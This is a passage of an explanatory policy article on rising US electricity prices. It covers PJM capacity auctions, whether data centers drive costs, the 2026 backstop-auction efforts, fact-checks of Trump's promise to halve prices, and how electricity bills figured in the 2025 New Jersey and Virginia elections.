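The total cost of wholesale power in PJM rose from $43.5 billion in 2024 to $67 billion in 2025. The auction totals suggest that capacity accounted for roughly $7 billion of that increase, since the higher capacity price applied for only seven months of the year. Most of the rest must have come from energy, whose price depends heavily on the price of natural gas.

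A Bloomberg News analysis in September 2025 found that wholesale electricity cost as much as 267% more than five years earlier in some places near data centers. Critics of data centers often misreport this as a 267% rise in nearby households' electricity bills. The figure was also the top of a range, and the comparison began in 2020, when the pandemic had made power unusually cheap.

Household bills have not risen by anything close to 267%, which would turn a $148 monthly bill into one of $543. If the wholesale price in some town rose by 267%, from 1.4 cents per kWh to about 5.1 cents, and the utility passed on the whole increase, a household using 900 kWh a month would pay about $34 more. That would be painful, but it is about a quarter of the $148 bill, and the analysis did not show that data centers had caused all of the increase.

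### The January 2026 agreement

On January 15, 2026, almost six weeks before the State of the Union address, the White House made a more detailed attempt to deal with the same problem. Wright and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who lead the National Energy Dominance Council, signed a statement of principles with the governors of PJM's 13 states. CBS News' *Trump administration calls on tech companies to pay energy bill* described the statement as a call for technology companies to pay for new power plants in the region.

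The signatories wanted PJM to hold a special "backstop" auction for new plants by September 2026, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability*. Winners would get guaranteed revenue for 15 years, and the Department of Energy expected more than $15 billion of construction. PJM would meanwhile keep limiting what existing plants could earn in the ordinary auction.

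This design addresses the problem with a single price. In the small grid above, the operator could pay $300 for the 5 MW it lacked and keep paying $100 for everything else. The data center's arrival would then cost $1,000 a day more than if the extra power had been available at $100, but it would not triple everyone's bill.

Data centers were to pay for the new plants unless they had arranged their own capacity or agreed to have their power cut during shortages. PJM cannot collect the money from them directly, since it bills utilities and suppliers. In the text signed for the National Energy Dominance Council (2026), the governors therefore promised to use "all available authorities" to make their utility commissions assign the cost to new data centers. However, governors have only partial control over these commissions, and some commissions are more independent than others.

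The statement could only "urge" PJM to act, because FERC, not the White House, regulates PJM. But it named a mechanism, a deadline and a group of customers who would pay, none of which Trump offered Congress in February.

PJM's board announced its own plan on January 16. It ordered the backstop purchase to start immediately and asked for views on extending the price cap. Data centers could choose whether to bring their own generation, but those that did not might have to cut their use before an emergency affected other customers (PJM, 2026). The White House can take only part of the credit for this plan, because PJM had already been working with utilities, states and companies on rules for large users (Latham & Watkins, *US Data Center Demand*, 2026).

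Shapiro also sought credit, saying in a statement from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania that the White House was "following Pennsylvania’s lead" and that he had insisted on including the cap.

### What came of it

The cap succeeded quickly. FERC approved extending it to two more auctions, and in July 2026 it held the price at $325. The cap protects customers from a bigger increase but adds no supply, and PJM warns in its auction report that a cap can reduce supply by discouraging investment. An analyst quoted by Utility Dive feared an "intervention doom loop", in which each measure to hold prices down scares off investors and makes another measure necessary.

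The backstop auction missed its deadline. PJM sent FERC its proposal on July 31 and planned to take offers from September 30. Maryland's consumer advocate objected that the plan could expose the state's customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). On September 29, FERC accepted most of the proposal but suspended it for five months, mainly over who would pay, which delayed the process (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). The Department of Energy then urged PJM to make large new users pay for the plants and other infrastructure they need, as the governors and the White House had already requested in January (*Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026).

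PJM filed a new version on October 29. Bidding would open on March 1, 2027, with results on May 10. PJM would pay an average of up to $555 per megawatt-day, 1.7 times the July price, for as long as 15 years (PJM 2026). If it bought all 6,800 MW it had planned, the cost could reach about $1.4 billion a year. PJM would divide the charges among its zones according to how much large-user demand each was adding, and leave the states to ensure that households did not pay them.

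After utilities lowered their forecasts of large new users, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that PJM's purchase might need to be only 630 MW, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). The new rules give utilities a reason to forecast cautiously, because a zone that reports less growth will owe less. Their earlier forecasts had helped set the July auction price for everyone, though the price might have reached the cap anyway, since PJM would be slightly short even with the lower numbers. The revisions show that households had to buy capacity for uncertain demand.

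Consumer advocates raised this objection to the next auction, due on December 9, 2026. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that they and the market monitor asked PJM to wait until it had removed data centers from the forecast. When PJM refused, the advocates of Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio went to FERC and asked for a separate auction for data centers, so that the companies would pay for their own capacity. They also warned that FERC might be unable to undo the result of the December auction.

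PJM replied that this was a "sweeping change" to seek less than two weeks before the auction and that its forecasts are always uncertain. Its board chair, Paula Conboy, pointed to the price cap and argued that leaving out data centers could weaken reliability, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026).

Her argument about reliability has some force, since a lower price could lead more old plants to close. But in July PJM bought 138,318 of the 139,595 MW on offer, or 99%, so a higher forecast mostly raises the price of the same plants. PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) lists a cap of $337.83 and a floor of $181.91 for the December auction. Even at the floor, capacity would cost six times what it did in 2024/25.

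As of early December 2026, the January agreement had helped extend a price cap, but it had not yet funded any power plants or imposed charges on any data centers.

### The national evidence

PJM is one region, and the best national research suggests the opposite. Wiser and colleagues compared changes in states' electricity prices between 2019 and 2024 with possible causes, including growth in electricity use, fuel costs and state energy policies. They found that average prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall in states where electricity use grew and rise in states where it shrank.

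*Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), an update by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group, adds that the pattern does not seem to change in states with many data centers. Wiser and colleagues ask "Crisis – what crisis?" in a related presentation. According to preliminary figures, average retail prices in 2025, adjusted for inflation, were only 3% higher than in 2019 and 6% lower than in 2010.

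This is good evidence that data centers don't raise bills wherever they are built. It is weaker evidence that they lower bills, partly because low prices may attract data centers. Companies that use a lot of electricity look for places where it is cheap and likely to stay cheap.

A state's average price across all its customers can also mislead, because a change in the mix of customers can lower it without lowering anyone's rate. For example, a state that sells 8 billion kWh to households at 16 cents and 2 billion kWh to industry at 8 cents would have an average price of 14.4 cents. If data centers bought another 2 billion kWh at 8 cents, the average would fall to 13.3 cents, although households would still pay 16 cents.

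The comparison between states and the study by Lahvis and colleagues do not really contradict each other, mainly because they cover different periods. The comparison stops in 2024, before PJM's ninefold increase reached customers in June 2025. For most of the years it covers, many grids had capacity to spare, and the researchers found that new supply was fairly cheap. They say the past "may not be a prelude" and give PJM as the example. Lahvis and colleagues, whose study came out in August 2026, describe a grid with no power to spare and call data centers the "primary driver" of the risk that PJM will run short.

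### Other reasons bills went up

Researchers at Berkeley Lab and Brattle found that transmission and distribution drove most of the recent increase in utilities' costs in most of the country. Much of the equipment is old, and utilities have been replacing it while transformers and labor have become more expensive. They would have had to do much of this work even without AI, but new data centers can add to it, as PJM's $11.8 billion of new transmission projects showed.

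Natural gas prices explain many of the sudden movements in electricity prices. Over the long run, gas became cheaper after adjusting for inflation, which held wholesale electricity prices down. But gas prices rose sharply in 2022 and again between 2024 and 2025. Households that notice the second increase as a new data center opens nearby may understandably blame the data center.

Extreme weather adds costs that last for years. WRI, an environmental research group, lists wildfires and hurricanes among the main causes of higher bills in its review of the evidence. After a hurricane, a utility borrows to rebuild its lines and recovers the money through a charge on bills. In California, utilities have spent heavily on burying wires, clearing trees and covering liability for fires their equipment started.

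State policies also raised bills, though their effect was narrower than Republicans usually suggest. Wiser and colleagues found some of the largest increases in states that required utilities to buy renewable energy where it was relatively expensive. Generous payments for rooftop solar had a similar effect. Families with solar panels buy less from the utility but still rely on its wires, so families without panels pay more of the cost of those wires. The researchers did not find that wind and solar raised prices in general, and in many places new wind farms were among the cheapest supply available.

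These causes differ so much between states that a national ranking of them would not mean much. Wildfires, for example, matter a great deal in California but hardly at all in Ohio. Trump could cite a state to support his claim that Democratic policies raised prices, and Democrats could cite one to support their claim that data centers did.

### When new demand lowers the price

Wright and Burgum have argued that data centers do not raise bills and can lower them by helping to pay the grid's fixed costs.

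Suppose a utility has $1 billion of fixed costs a year and sells 10 billion kWh, so it charges 10 cents per kWh to cover them. A data center then buys another 2 billion kWh a year. If serving it adds no costs, the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If serving it adds $100 million a year, the charge falls to 9.2 cents, and a household using 900 kWh a month saves about $7.50 a month. At $200 million, the charge stays at 10 cents. At $400 million, it rises to 11.7 cents, and the household pays about $15 more a month.

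The new demand lowers the price only if it costs less per kilowatt-hour to serve than existing customers do. One advantage of data centers is that they run day and night, so they buy a lot of electricity for each megawatt they need at the peak and make fuller use of lines and plants. S&P Global expects annual energy use in PJM to grow faster than peak demand for this reason. A data center that agrees to cut its use in the few hours when the grid is most strained has a further advantage, because it may need no new capacity.

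A utility that owns its plants, has spare capacity and charges the data center for the data center's connection could therefore meet the condition. Wright and Burgum are right about places served by such utilities, and the state comparisons suggest there used to be many.

PJM does not currently meet that condition. It is prepared to pay $555 for new capacity, far more than the $325 it will pay for existing capacity, so each addition raises the average. The example also assumes that the cost of existing plants stays at $1 billion, which is roughly true when a regulated utility owns them. In PJM's auction, that cost is not fixed. Demand from data centers raised the price paid for plants that companies had built decades earlier, and the monitor estimates that this demand added $6.3 billion to the cost of the latest auction alone.

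The calculation also depends on whether the data center gets built. A utility that spends $150 million to serve one expects it to add 2 billion kWh of sales, enough to lower the charge to 9.6 cents. If the developer cancels after the utility has built the lines, the $1.15 billion in total costs is spread over the original 10 billion kWh, and the charge rises to 11.5 cents. PJM forecasts that its peak demand will rise from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030, largely because of data centers, but its utilities have recently shown that they can revise such forecasts quickly.

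## Trump's promise to halve electricity prices

Trump promised in 2024 to cut electricity bills in half within 12 months of taking office, or 18 at most. He took office on January 20, 2025, so the 12-month deadline passed five weeks before his State of the Union address, and the 18-month deadline fell on July 20, 2026.

### The wording of the promise

Trump made the promise at a rally in Asheville, North Carolina, on August 14, 2024. He said he would be "slashing energy and electricity prices by half within 12 months", or 18 months at most, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump coming up short on promise to cut electricity costs*. ABC11's *Thousands flock to Asheville to hear former President Trump's message* quotes him calling this an "ambitious goal" and adding "at least half".

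He repeated the promise over the next five weeks, usually referring to "energy" and giving only the 12-month deadline. In Michigan on August 29, he described a "goal" of cutting "your energy costs in half" (Cama, 2024, *Trump says he'll declare national emergency on energy*). On September 5, he told a business audience in New York that his plan would cut energy prices "in half or more than that", according to the transcript from The Economic Club of New York (2024). By September 18, he was saying "we will" instead of describing a goal, followed by "Half!", in a quotation that Senate Democrats later included in a report on his broken promises.

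In Asheville, Trump named electricity separately from other energy, and in New York he listed electricity rates among the prices that cheaper energy would bring down. Even if he meant energy as a whole, including gasoline, prices did not halve. The energy component of the consumer price index, which combines gasoline, electricity, heating oil and piped gas, was 0.1% lower in January 2026 than a year earlier. By October 2026 it was about 25% higher than when he took office.

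In New York, Trump also said he would achieve the cut by declaring a national emergency and rapidly approving drilling, pipelines and power plants, and that prices would "fall immediately in anticipation" of the new supply. Oil prices can fall this way, because traders who expect a glut next year will pay less today. Most household electricity rates do not, because they depend on costs utilities have already incurred and contracts they have already signed.

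In the same passage, he said the United States would need twice its current electricity to be "dominant" in AI. Prices could halve while demand doubled if supply grew even faster, but that was hardly possible within 18 months. The wait for gas turbines alone later reached five years.

### Prices since January 2025

Two federal series track household electricity prices. The EIA reports the residential price in cents per kilowatt-hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes an electricity index as part of the consumer price index. The index is set at 100 for 1982–84, so a reading of 300 means that electricity costs three times as much as it did then.

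| | Residential price (cents per kWh) | Electricity index |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, Trump takes office | 15.94 | 281.9 |
| The promise: half of that | 7.97 | 140.9 |
| January 2026, after 12 months | 17.45 | 299.7 |
| Summer 2026, after 18 months | 18.16 (August) | about 312 (July) |

The January prices come from YCharts' *US Average Retail Price of Electricity in the Residential Sector* (2026), which republishes EIA data, and the January index figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). Keeping the promise would have cut the monthly bill for a household using 900 kWh from about $143 to $72. In August 2026, the same amount of electricity cost about $163.

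In January 2026, the last month for which either agency had collected prices before the State of the Union address, the residential price was 9.5% higher than a year earlier and the index was 6.3% higher, compared with general inflation of 2.4%. The two increases differ because the agencies measure different things.

The EIA's price is easier to turn into a bill, but it is an average across all sales, so it can change even when no utility changes its rates. If a cold month raises sales in expensive New England more than in cheap Idaho, the national average goes up. The BLS collects prices in 75 urban areas, includes taxes and tries to compare prices for the same service. Its index better shows whether a household is paying more for the same electricity, though it leaves out rural areas.

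The BLS also publishes an average price per kilowatt-hour, which was 19.7 cents in July 2026, according to *Average Price* (2026), a page on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service. According to an accompanying note, the index should be used instead to measure change over time. Comparing 19.7 cents with the EIA's 15.94 cents for January 2025 gives an increase of 24%, but most of that comes from switching between the two agencies' methods.

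### Why the months have to match

Comparing prices from different months of the year can mislead almost as badly. On the day the 18 months ran out, Reason's *Trump's 18-Month Deadline To Cut Electricity Prices in Half Has Arrived* (2026) reported that residential rates had risen 18% from January 2025 to April 2026, but 7.3% from April 2025 to April 2026.

Both figures are correct. Together they imply that the price rose about 10% in the first three months of Trump's term, to roughly 17.5 cents. But the price was still about 17.5 cents the following January, so most of that early increase was probably seasonal.

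Fixed charges are one reason. Suppose a household pays $15 a month plus 15 cents per kWh. If it uses 1,000 kWh in January, it pays $165, or 16.5 cents per kWh. If it uses 600 kWh in April, when it needs little heating or cooling, it pays $105, or 17.5 cents. Its average price has gone up 6%, although its rates are the same and its bill is $60 lower. Some utilities also charge higher rates in summer.

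The BLS corrects for this by estimating the usual price movement for each month and removing it, which it calls seasonal adjustment. In October 2026, its electricity index fell 0.7% before adjustment but rose 0.9% after it, so a president could truthfully have said that prices fell that month while his opponents truthfully said that they rose.

An 18-month deadline is awkward because it compares a January with a July, and electricity prices vary by season. On seasonally adjusted figures, the electricity index was about 8% higher in July 2026 than in January 2025. Comparing July with July also avoids the problem. Electricity prices rose 5.5% in the year to July 2025, according to Political Wire's *Trump's Vow to Cut Electricity Prices Falls Flat* (2025), and 4.2% in the following year, according to Fox Business' *Inflation cooled in July but remained elevated as Fed weighs rate hikes*. Together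 that is about 10% over two years, but Biden was president for the first six months.

Electricity prices rose 4.4% in the year to September 2026, the latest annual change available in FRED's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026). October has no annual figure because a government shutdown stopped the BLS from collecting most prices in October 2025. After seasonal adjustment, electricity cost about 9% more in October 2026 than when Trump took office.

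In the year to August 2026, the average electricity price across all customers, including businesses, fell in only four states. The biggest fall was 18.2%, in Connecticut, according to the EIA, far short of the half Trump promised. In Georgia, the average price rose 17.3%.

### Whether anyone could have kept it

Travis Fisher, who directs energy policy studies at the libertarian Cato Institute, told Reason that halving electricity prices was "an impossible promise to deliver on" because the federal government has so little to do with retail rates. At the 2024 average price, a monthly bill for 900 kWh was $148, so halving it required a $74 cut. Wholesale power for the same usage costs about $47 at 2026 prices, so even free wholesale electricity would leave the cut about $27 a month short.

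Trump could have come closer to his goal, or at least avoided pushing prices up. Reason points to his tariffs, which made imported transformers and electrical steel more expensive, and to his efforts to stop offshore wind. In March 2026, the month the companies signed the pledge, the government agreed to give the French energy company TotalEnergies nearly $1 billion to abandon wind farms planned off New York and North Carolina. Fisher is "not a fan" of offshore wind, which he says mostly gets built with subsidies and mandates, but he thought that plants canceled under such deals could have lowered PJM's auction price. None of them would have been running by July 2026, so canceling them didn't cause Trump to miss his deadline, but their absence will matter more in the 2030s.

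### The administration's case in early 2026

The administration had some good figures to cite when Trump addressed Congress. Inflation fell from 2.7% in December to 2.4% in January, according to the report published 11 days before the speech. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was 2.5%, the lowest since March 2021, according to the US Inflation Calculator (2026). Gasoline was 7.5% cheaper than a year before.

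These figures were accurate, but they did not show whether Trump had kept his promise. Core inflation, one of the administration's best numbers, excludes energy prices, including electricity, because they are volatile. And low inflation means that prices are still rising slowly, whereas Trump had promised to lower the price of electricity.

Cheaper gasoline was the strongest part of Trump's case, although he and others exaggerated it. In a national address on December 17, 2025, Trump said gasoline was under $2.50 a gallon in much of the country and had just reached $1.99 in some states. Reuters (2025) found that the national average was $2.896 and that the cheapest state, Oklahoma, averaged $2.343. A month later, GBH's *Trump promised to cut energy bills in half* (2026) put the annual fall in gasoline prices at about 20%, but the official figure was 7.5%.

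His policies probably deserve only a little of the credit for that fall. Reuters attributed it to cheaper crude oil, the price of which had been pushed down by OPEC's production increases and slower economic growth. GBH reported that American companies were not drilling more, because oil was too cheap to make it worthwhile.

The administration mainly blamed Biden for high electricity prices. When the companies signed the pledge at the White House on March 4, Trump said that many working families' utility bills had risen "more than 30 percent" under his predecessor (Senate Democrats, *President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable*, 2026). The EIA's *Average Price of Electricity to Ultimate Customers* shows that the residential price rose 25%, from 13.15 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 to 16.48 in 2024. Trump was talking about bills, not prices, and may have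 included natural gas. A different series or starting month could also bring the figure closer to 30%, so his claim was somewhat high but not absurd.

The 25% rise over four years under Biden was also less useful to Trump than it sounded, because it averages only about 6% a year. In Trump's first year, electricity went up 6.3% by the BLS index and 9.5% by the EIA's price, which is at least as fast as under Biden and much faster than in Biden's last full year, when the residential price rose 3%. After adjusting for general inflation, electricity cost only about 4% more in 2024 than in 2020. It rose by about the same amount in the year to January 2026 alone, even by the BLS index, the lower of the two measures.

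Trump's claim that he had "inherited a mess" has some merit. Rates follow costs with a delay, and Reason, though critical of him, agreed that he had inherited a "slow-moving train crash" of rising demand and closing power plants. But if prices take years to respond to policy, Trump should not have promised to halve them in 12 months. He used the delay only later, to explain the increase.

Trump made two other claims on March 4 that were wrong or nearly so. He said that Biden's inflation was the worst in the country's history, or in 48 years, and that he would "take either one". Inflation peaked at 9.1% in June 2022, the highest in about 40 years. He also said that energy demand would "more than triple" by 2035. Electricity use would have to grow about 13% a year to triple by then. Electricity sales in August 2026 were 4.6% higher than in August 2025, which was cooler, and nine years of growth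 at that rate would raise demand by about half.

In the December address, Trump also promised 1,600 new power plants within a year. E&E News' *Fact-checking Trump's energy claims* lists this among his false statements, along with his claims about gasoline and the cost of electricity.

Trump also treated "affordability" as a Democratic slogan, which fit the same defense. Blaming Democrats could work for prices that had stopped rising, but it was harder with electricity, because voters could compare this January's bill with last January's and see an increase that had happened entirely under Trump. Wright accepted more of the risk by inviting voters to fire him over prices, although voters can remove an appointed energy secretary only by voting out the president's party.

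### A small part of inflation and a large part of a bill

Electricity makes up only 2.489% of the spending in the consumer price index. Multiplying that weight by the 6.3% annual increase gives its approximate contribution to inflation:

0.02489 × 6.3% = 0.16 percentage points

Electricity accounted for about a fifteenth of the 2.4% inflation rate in January 2026. If electricity prices had not changed, inflation would have been about 2.2%, a difference few people would have noticed.

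The same calculation for gasoline, which had a weight of 2.895% and fell 7.5%, gives −0.22 points. This more than offset the rise in electricity prices. Piped gas rose 9.8% and made up most of the difference, so the overall energy index ended the year almost unchanged, and an official looking at it would have seen no energy problem.

A 6.3% increase adds $9.45 to a household's $150 monthly bill, or about $113 a year. Senate Democrats cite an estimate that the average household paid about $110 more for electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Their report is partisan, but the figure is consistent with the official index.

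The difference is much larger when measured against Trump's promise, which had led this household to expect a monthly bill of $75. It was paying $159.45, which is more than $84 extra a month, or about $1,000 a year.

Cheaper gasoline might have made up for the increase for some households. A family that bought 40 gallons a month at $3 saved $9 when the price fell 7.5%, nearly as much as the $9.45 it lost on electricity, while a retired couple who drove very little had almost no savings to offset the same loss. Poorer households also feel the increase more, because a $150 monthly bill takes 6% of an annual income of $30,000 but 1.5% of an income of $120,000. The price index averages all these households together.

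Most people have only one company that can deliver their electricity, so they can't shop around as drivers do for gas, and that company can cut them off if they don't pay. People could also blame the increase on a nearby data center, whether or not it was responsible, but they had nothing similar nearby to blame for the price of beef or car insurance. These differences probably explain more of the anger than the size of the increase does, since $9.45 a month is not a large sum for most families.

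Bills can also rise faster than prices, which makes it harder for politicians to get credit for restraining prices. For summer 2026, the EIA expected the average monthly bill in the Pacific states to rise 5.6%, to $173. It attributed only 1.1 percentage points of that increase to higher prices and most of the rest to people using more electricity.

### What the pledge could do about it

The pledge was meant to address one possible cause of future increases in electricity bills, the cost of serving new data centers. It could not lower the bills people were already getting. Even reversing the whole 6.3% increase, whatever its causes, would have saved the household in the example $9.45, about a ninth of the reduction needed to reach Trump's target.

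Trump nevertheless presented the pledge as a way to cut prices. On March 4 he said that bills were "going to be actually going down" and that it would "take a little while but not long". But in the same remarks he said that "unfortunately" it would take some time and that whoever followed him as president would have "some big advantage". Eighteen months after promising to halve prices within a year, he was promising a fall of unspecified size that might come under his successor.

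He also conceded more about data centers than he had in his address to Congress. He told the executives they needed "some PR help" because people believed data centers raised electricity prices. He denied that this was happening, but then said that "for the areas where it did happen, it won't happen anymore". He later said that the early data centers had connected to utilities and ended up "raising the rates".

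The pledge was a politically attractive answer to the missed promise because nobody can directly check whether it has worked. Anyone could check the earlier target against a monthly statistic, but a household cannot see the increase it would have faced without the pledge. The pledge also moved responsibility from the president to the companies. By July, Reason judged that the pledge had "not really made an impact", though it thought this could change if more governors and utilities joined.

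### The war and the price of fuel

The war with Iran began within days of the speech, and on March 4 Trump called it a "little interlude" in his work of bringing down costs. The war deprived the administration of its most favorable statistic. Fighting disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' energy index rose 10.9% in March alone. Annual inflation rose from 2.4% in February to 4.2% in May.

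Gasoline prices fell back 9.7% in June, but attacks on a Saudi pipeline and on tankers pushed oil prices up again in September. Gasoline averaged $4.35 a gallon that month and diesel $6.29, according to the EIA. A family buying 40 gallons of gasoline a month was paying about $56 more than just before the State of the Union address, when the average was $2.94. The last inflation report before the midterm elections, published on October 14, showed a one-month increase of 9.1% in gasoline prices.

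By October, gasoline cost 37.4% more than a year earlier. It made up about 3% of the price index at the start of that period, so the increase added more than one percentage point to inflation, roughly ten times as much as electricity did.

The war had little effect on electricity prices in most of the country, because it did not push up natural gas prices for long. Exports of liquefied gas rose, but American production rose enough to offset them. In August, gas at Henry Hub, the main US trading point, cost $2.76 per million British thermal units, the lowest in 12 months, according to the EIA. The exception was Hawaii, which burns oil for much of its electricity. Its average price across all customers was 25.6% higher in August than a year before, the largest increase of any state.

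The seasonally adjusted national electricity price index fell 0.7% in February, jumped 2.1% in April and was slightly lower in September than in May. Between January and October 2026, electricity prices rose by about 3%, while consumer prices overall rose by almost 4%. A year earlier, electricity prices had been rising more than twice as fast as other prices, so the administration could have presented this as progress. But electricity compared better partly because the war had made other things more expensive, and its price was still more than double what Trump had promised.

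Winter is unlikely to change this. The EIA's *Mixed outlook for energy expenditures this winter* (2026) forecasts that homes heated with natural gas will spend 9% less on energy than last winter, while the more than 40% of homes that heat with electricity will pay about 4% more for electricity. The roughly 3% of homes that use heating oil, mostly in the Northeast, would spend 21% more on it.

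## The 2025 elections in New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia

On November 4, 2025, less than four months before Trump's address, Democrats who had campaigned on electricity bills won by wide margins in New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia. Until then, power bills had not been an issue in most mainstream elections, according to Reuters. Afterward, politicians in both parties acted as if power bills could lose them elections. The evidence that they can is strongest in Georgia, mixed in New Jersey and weak in Virginia.

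### New Jersey

The New Jersey Board of Public Utilities (2025), the state's utility commission, announced in February that most households' bills would rise by 17% to 20% on June 1. The monthly bill for a household using 650 kWh with the utility PSE&G would rise from $155.84 to $182.71. The board mainly blamed PJM's capacity auction, where the price had risen ninefold, and said it had no power to change the result. The increase took effect at the start of the air-conditioning season, five months before voters chose a governor.

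Mikie Sherrill, the Democratic candidate, responded on August 20 by promising to declare a state of emergency on her first day in office and freeze utility rates. She said the average family would not "see an increase in utility rates for an entire year" (Blackburn, 2025, *Sherrill says she'll freeze utility bills in first year as governor*). She blamed PJM for failing to connect new power plants and said her attorney general would sue it. She also wanted more solar power, batteries and a new nuclear plant. Two days later the sitting governor, Phil Murphy, also a Democrat, said he wasn't sure how a freeze would work (Blackburn, 2025, *Murphy not sure how Sherrill's energy price freeze proposal would work*).

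Her Republican opponent, Jack Ciattarelli, blamed Murphy's policies, especially his support for offshore wind, and said they had forced the state to import expensive electricity. He proposed leaving the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a group of states that charge fossil fuel plants for their carbon emissions. He said in a debate quoted by PhillyVoice that this would save customers "half a billion dollars a year". He also promised to reopen closed power plants and expand nuclear power, according to The Washington Times (2025).

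Ciattarelli's explanation does not fit the timing well. New Jersey had rejoined the carbon program years before the jump, and customers were not paying for power from a major offshore wind project that had collapsed. In Virginia, the carbon program had cost Dominion's customers a little over $2 per bill before the state withdrew, according to Virginia Mercury's *With Democrats in charge in Virginia, Spanberger targets lower energy bills* (2025). PSE&G customers in New Jersey were facing an increase of almost $27. Ciattarelli's claim that New Jersey needed more power plants was stronger, though plants in one state would have had a limited effect on a price set for the whole region.

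Few voters shared Sherrill's view of PJM. Emerson College Polling's *Jersey Voters Blame Governor, Utility Companies for Utility Costs* (2025) surveyed 935 likely voters on September 22 and 23 and asked who was responsible for utility costs. Only 4% chose the grid operator, while 30% chose utility companies, 22% Governor Murphy and 7% the federal government. Another 35% blamed all of them. The most common answer was the utilities among Democrats and Murphy among Republicans, each at 36%.

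Sherrill won by about 13 points. The Center for American Progress Action Fund, a group aligned with the Democrats, called energy affordability the "defining issue" in both governors' races in its release *Energy Affordability Was Defining Issue in Virginia and New Jersey Governors' Races*. If that were true of New Jersey, she should have done best among the people most worried about electricity. The exit poll published by Fox News (2025) found the reverse. It asked 1,433 of the state's voters whether electricity costs where they lived were a problem:

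| View of electricity costs | Backed Sherrill | Backed Ciattarelli | Share of all voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major problem | 48% | 51% | 58% |
| Minor problem | 68% | 32% | 29% |
| No problem | 67% | 32% | 12% |

The three-point gap in the first row could be chance, but Sherrill clearly did much worse with these voters than with everyone else. Democrats had run the state for eight years, which gave people angry about their bills an obvious reason to vote against the party in power. Her promised freeze may still have kept many of them from doing so.

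Opposition to Trump explains more of Sherrill's vote. In the same poll, 41% of voters said opposing him was one reason for their choice, and 97% of those voters backed Sherrill, making up about seven in ten of her supporters. Ciattarelli won 65% to 34% among those who said Trump was not a factor. Advertisements that mentioned Trump accounted for 59% of the television spending on Sherrill's behalf, according to figures from the tracking firm AdImpact in Pluribus News' *Sherrill holds New Jersey governor's office for Democrats*.

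The people who turned out had also favored Kamala Harris over Trump in 2024, by 50% to 42%. That leaves roughly five points of Sherrill's margin to be explained by other factors, including the freeze. The freeze probably helped, because people remembered it. Upswing Research & Strategy's *NJ/VA Post-Election Survey* (2025), conducted for the Center for American Progress Action Fund, interviewed 600 voters in each state from November 4 to 6. In New Jersey, 19% mentioned a freeze or stopping price increases, without prompting, when asked what they had heard Sherrill say about energy. But voters trusted her over Ciattarelli on utility costs by only 9 points, her smallest lead on any of eight household costs.

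How much electricity seemed to matter to voters also depended heavily on the question. When Upswing asked voters to pick the two rising costs that concerned them most, 52% in New Jersey included utility bills. In October, pollsters at Rutgers University asked 795 voters to name the state's most important problem. Among likely voters, 5% said electric and utility costs, 36% said taxes and 21% said affordability, according to the Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *Majority of Voters Cite Taxes or Affordability as New Jersey's Top Problems*. Clint Andrews, a Rutgers researcher quoted in the Bloustein School's *Energy prices jolt Democratic victories* (2025), called the vote "the affordability election" and said electricity was "a subset of that".

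Sherrill signed two energy orders during her inaugural speech on January 20, 2026. The first was looser than a rate freeze. It required the utility board to give customers credits by July 1 to offset any increase in the price of power. The board also had to consider pausing utilities' requests for higher delivery charges and study other ways of paying utilities. Brian Lipman, the state's advocate for utility customers, told WHYY in *N.J. Gov. Sherrill wants to freeze rate hikes* that a pause could put the increases "on the credit card", with customers paying more in 2027 or paying interest. Some of the money for the credits was to come from the carbon program that Ciattarelli had wanted to leave.

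Keeping the promise cost little, at least for the power part of the bill. The state's February 2026 auction cut the typical PSE&G bill by $3.23 a month from June and raised the bill at JCP&L, another utility, by $2.23, an increase the credits would cancel. The board's president attributed the stable prices mostly to the cap that Governor Shapiro of Pennsylvania had negotiated with PJM, according to WHYY's *New Jersey ratepayers will catch a break on electricity prices*. Sherrill had been in office only a few weeks, and households were still paying the increase from the previous summer.

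### Virginia

Abigail Spanberger, the Democratic candidate for governor of Virginia, wanted data centers to pay "their fair share of the cost of new electricity generation and transmission", according to her platform as quoted in Tech Oversight's *Taking on Big Tech in the 2025 VA Governor's Race* (2025). Her proposal covered power lines as well as power plants, whereas Trump mentioned only plants when he told Congress about the companies' obligation. She avoided opposing the data centers themselves, and called for a statewide strategy to help local governments decide where they should go.

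Virginia Mercury found Spanberger's position short on specifics. The most detailed plan under consideration was a large-load tariff that Dominion had proposed to the state commission. Data centers and other very large users would sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they had reserved and at least 60% of the generation capacity. The decision was up to the commission, which had not yet ruled when Spanberger won.

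Spanberger's Republican opponent, Winsome Earle-Sears, mostly argued about where the power would come from. "That's all she wants, is solar and wind," she said of Spanberger in a debate, adding that the sun wasn't shining and the breeze wasn't blowing. The Associated Press' *Debate over energy costs fuels clear divide* (2025) also reports that Republican candidates for statewide office had accepted money from Dominion, while Clean Virginia, a group critical of the utility, backed all three Democrats.

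Spanberger won 57.5% of the vote, and Democrats gained 13 seats in the House of Delegates. Little of this can be traced to electricity prices. Fox News (2025) reported that nearly half of voters named the economy as the top issue, about six in ten said federal budget cuts had affected their family's finances, and two-thirds of Spanberger's supporters said they were voting to oppose Trump. It did not mention electricity in explaining her win. Virginia has many federal workers, and the federal government had been shut down since October 1. Even the outgoing Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, said the shutdown had fueled "quite a turnout", according to WTVR (2025).

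In Upswing's survey, only 2% of Virginia voters recalled Spanberger saying she would make data centers pay, and 24% had heard nothing from her about energy. Forty percent named utility bills among their top two cost concerns, fewer than named groceries or health care.
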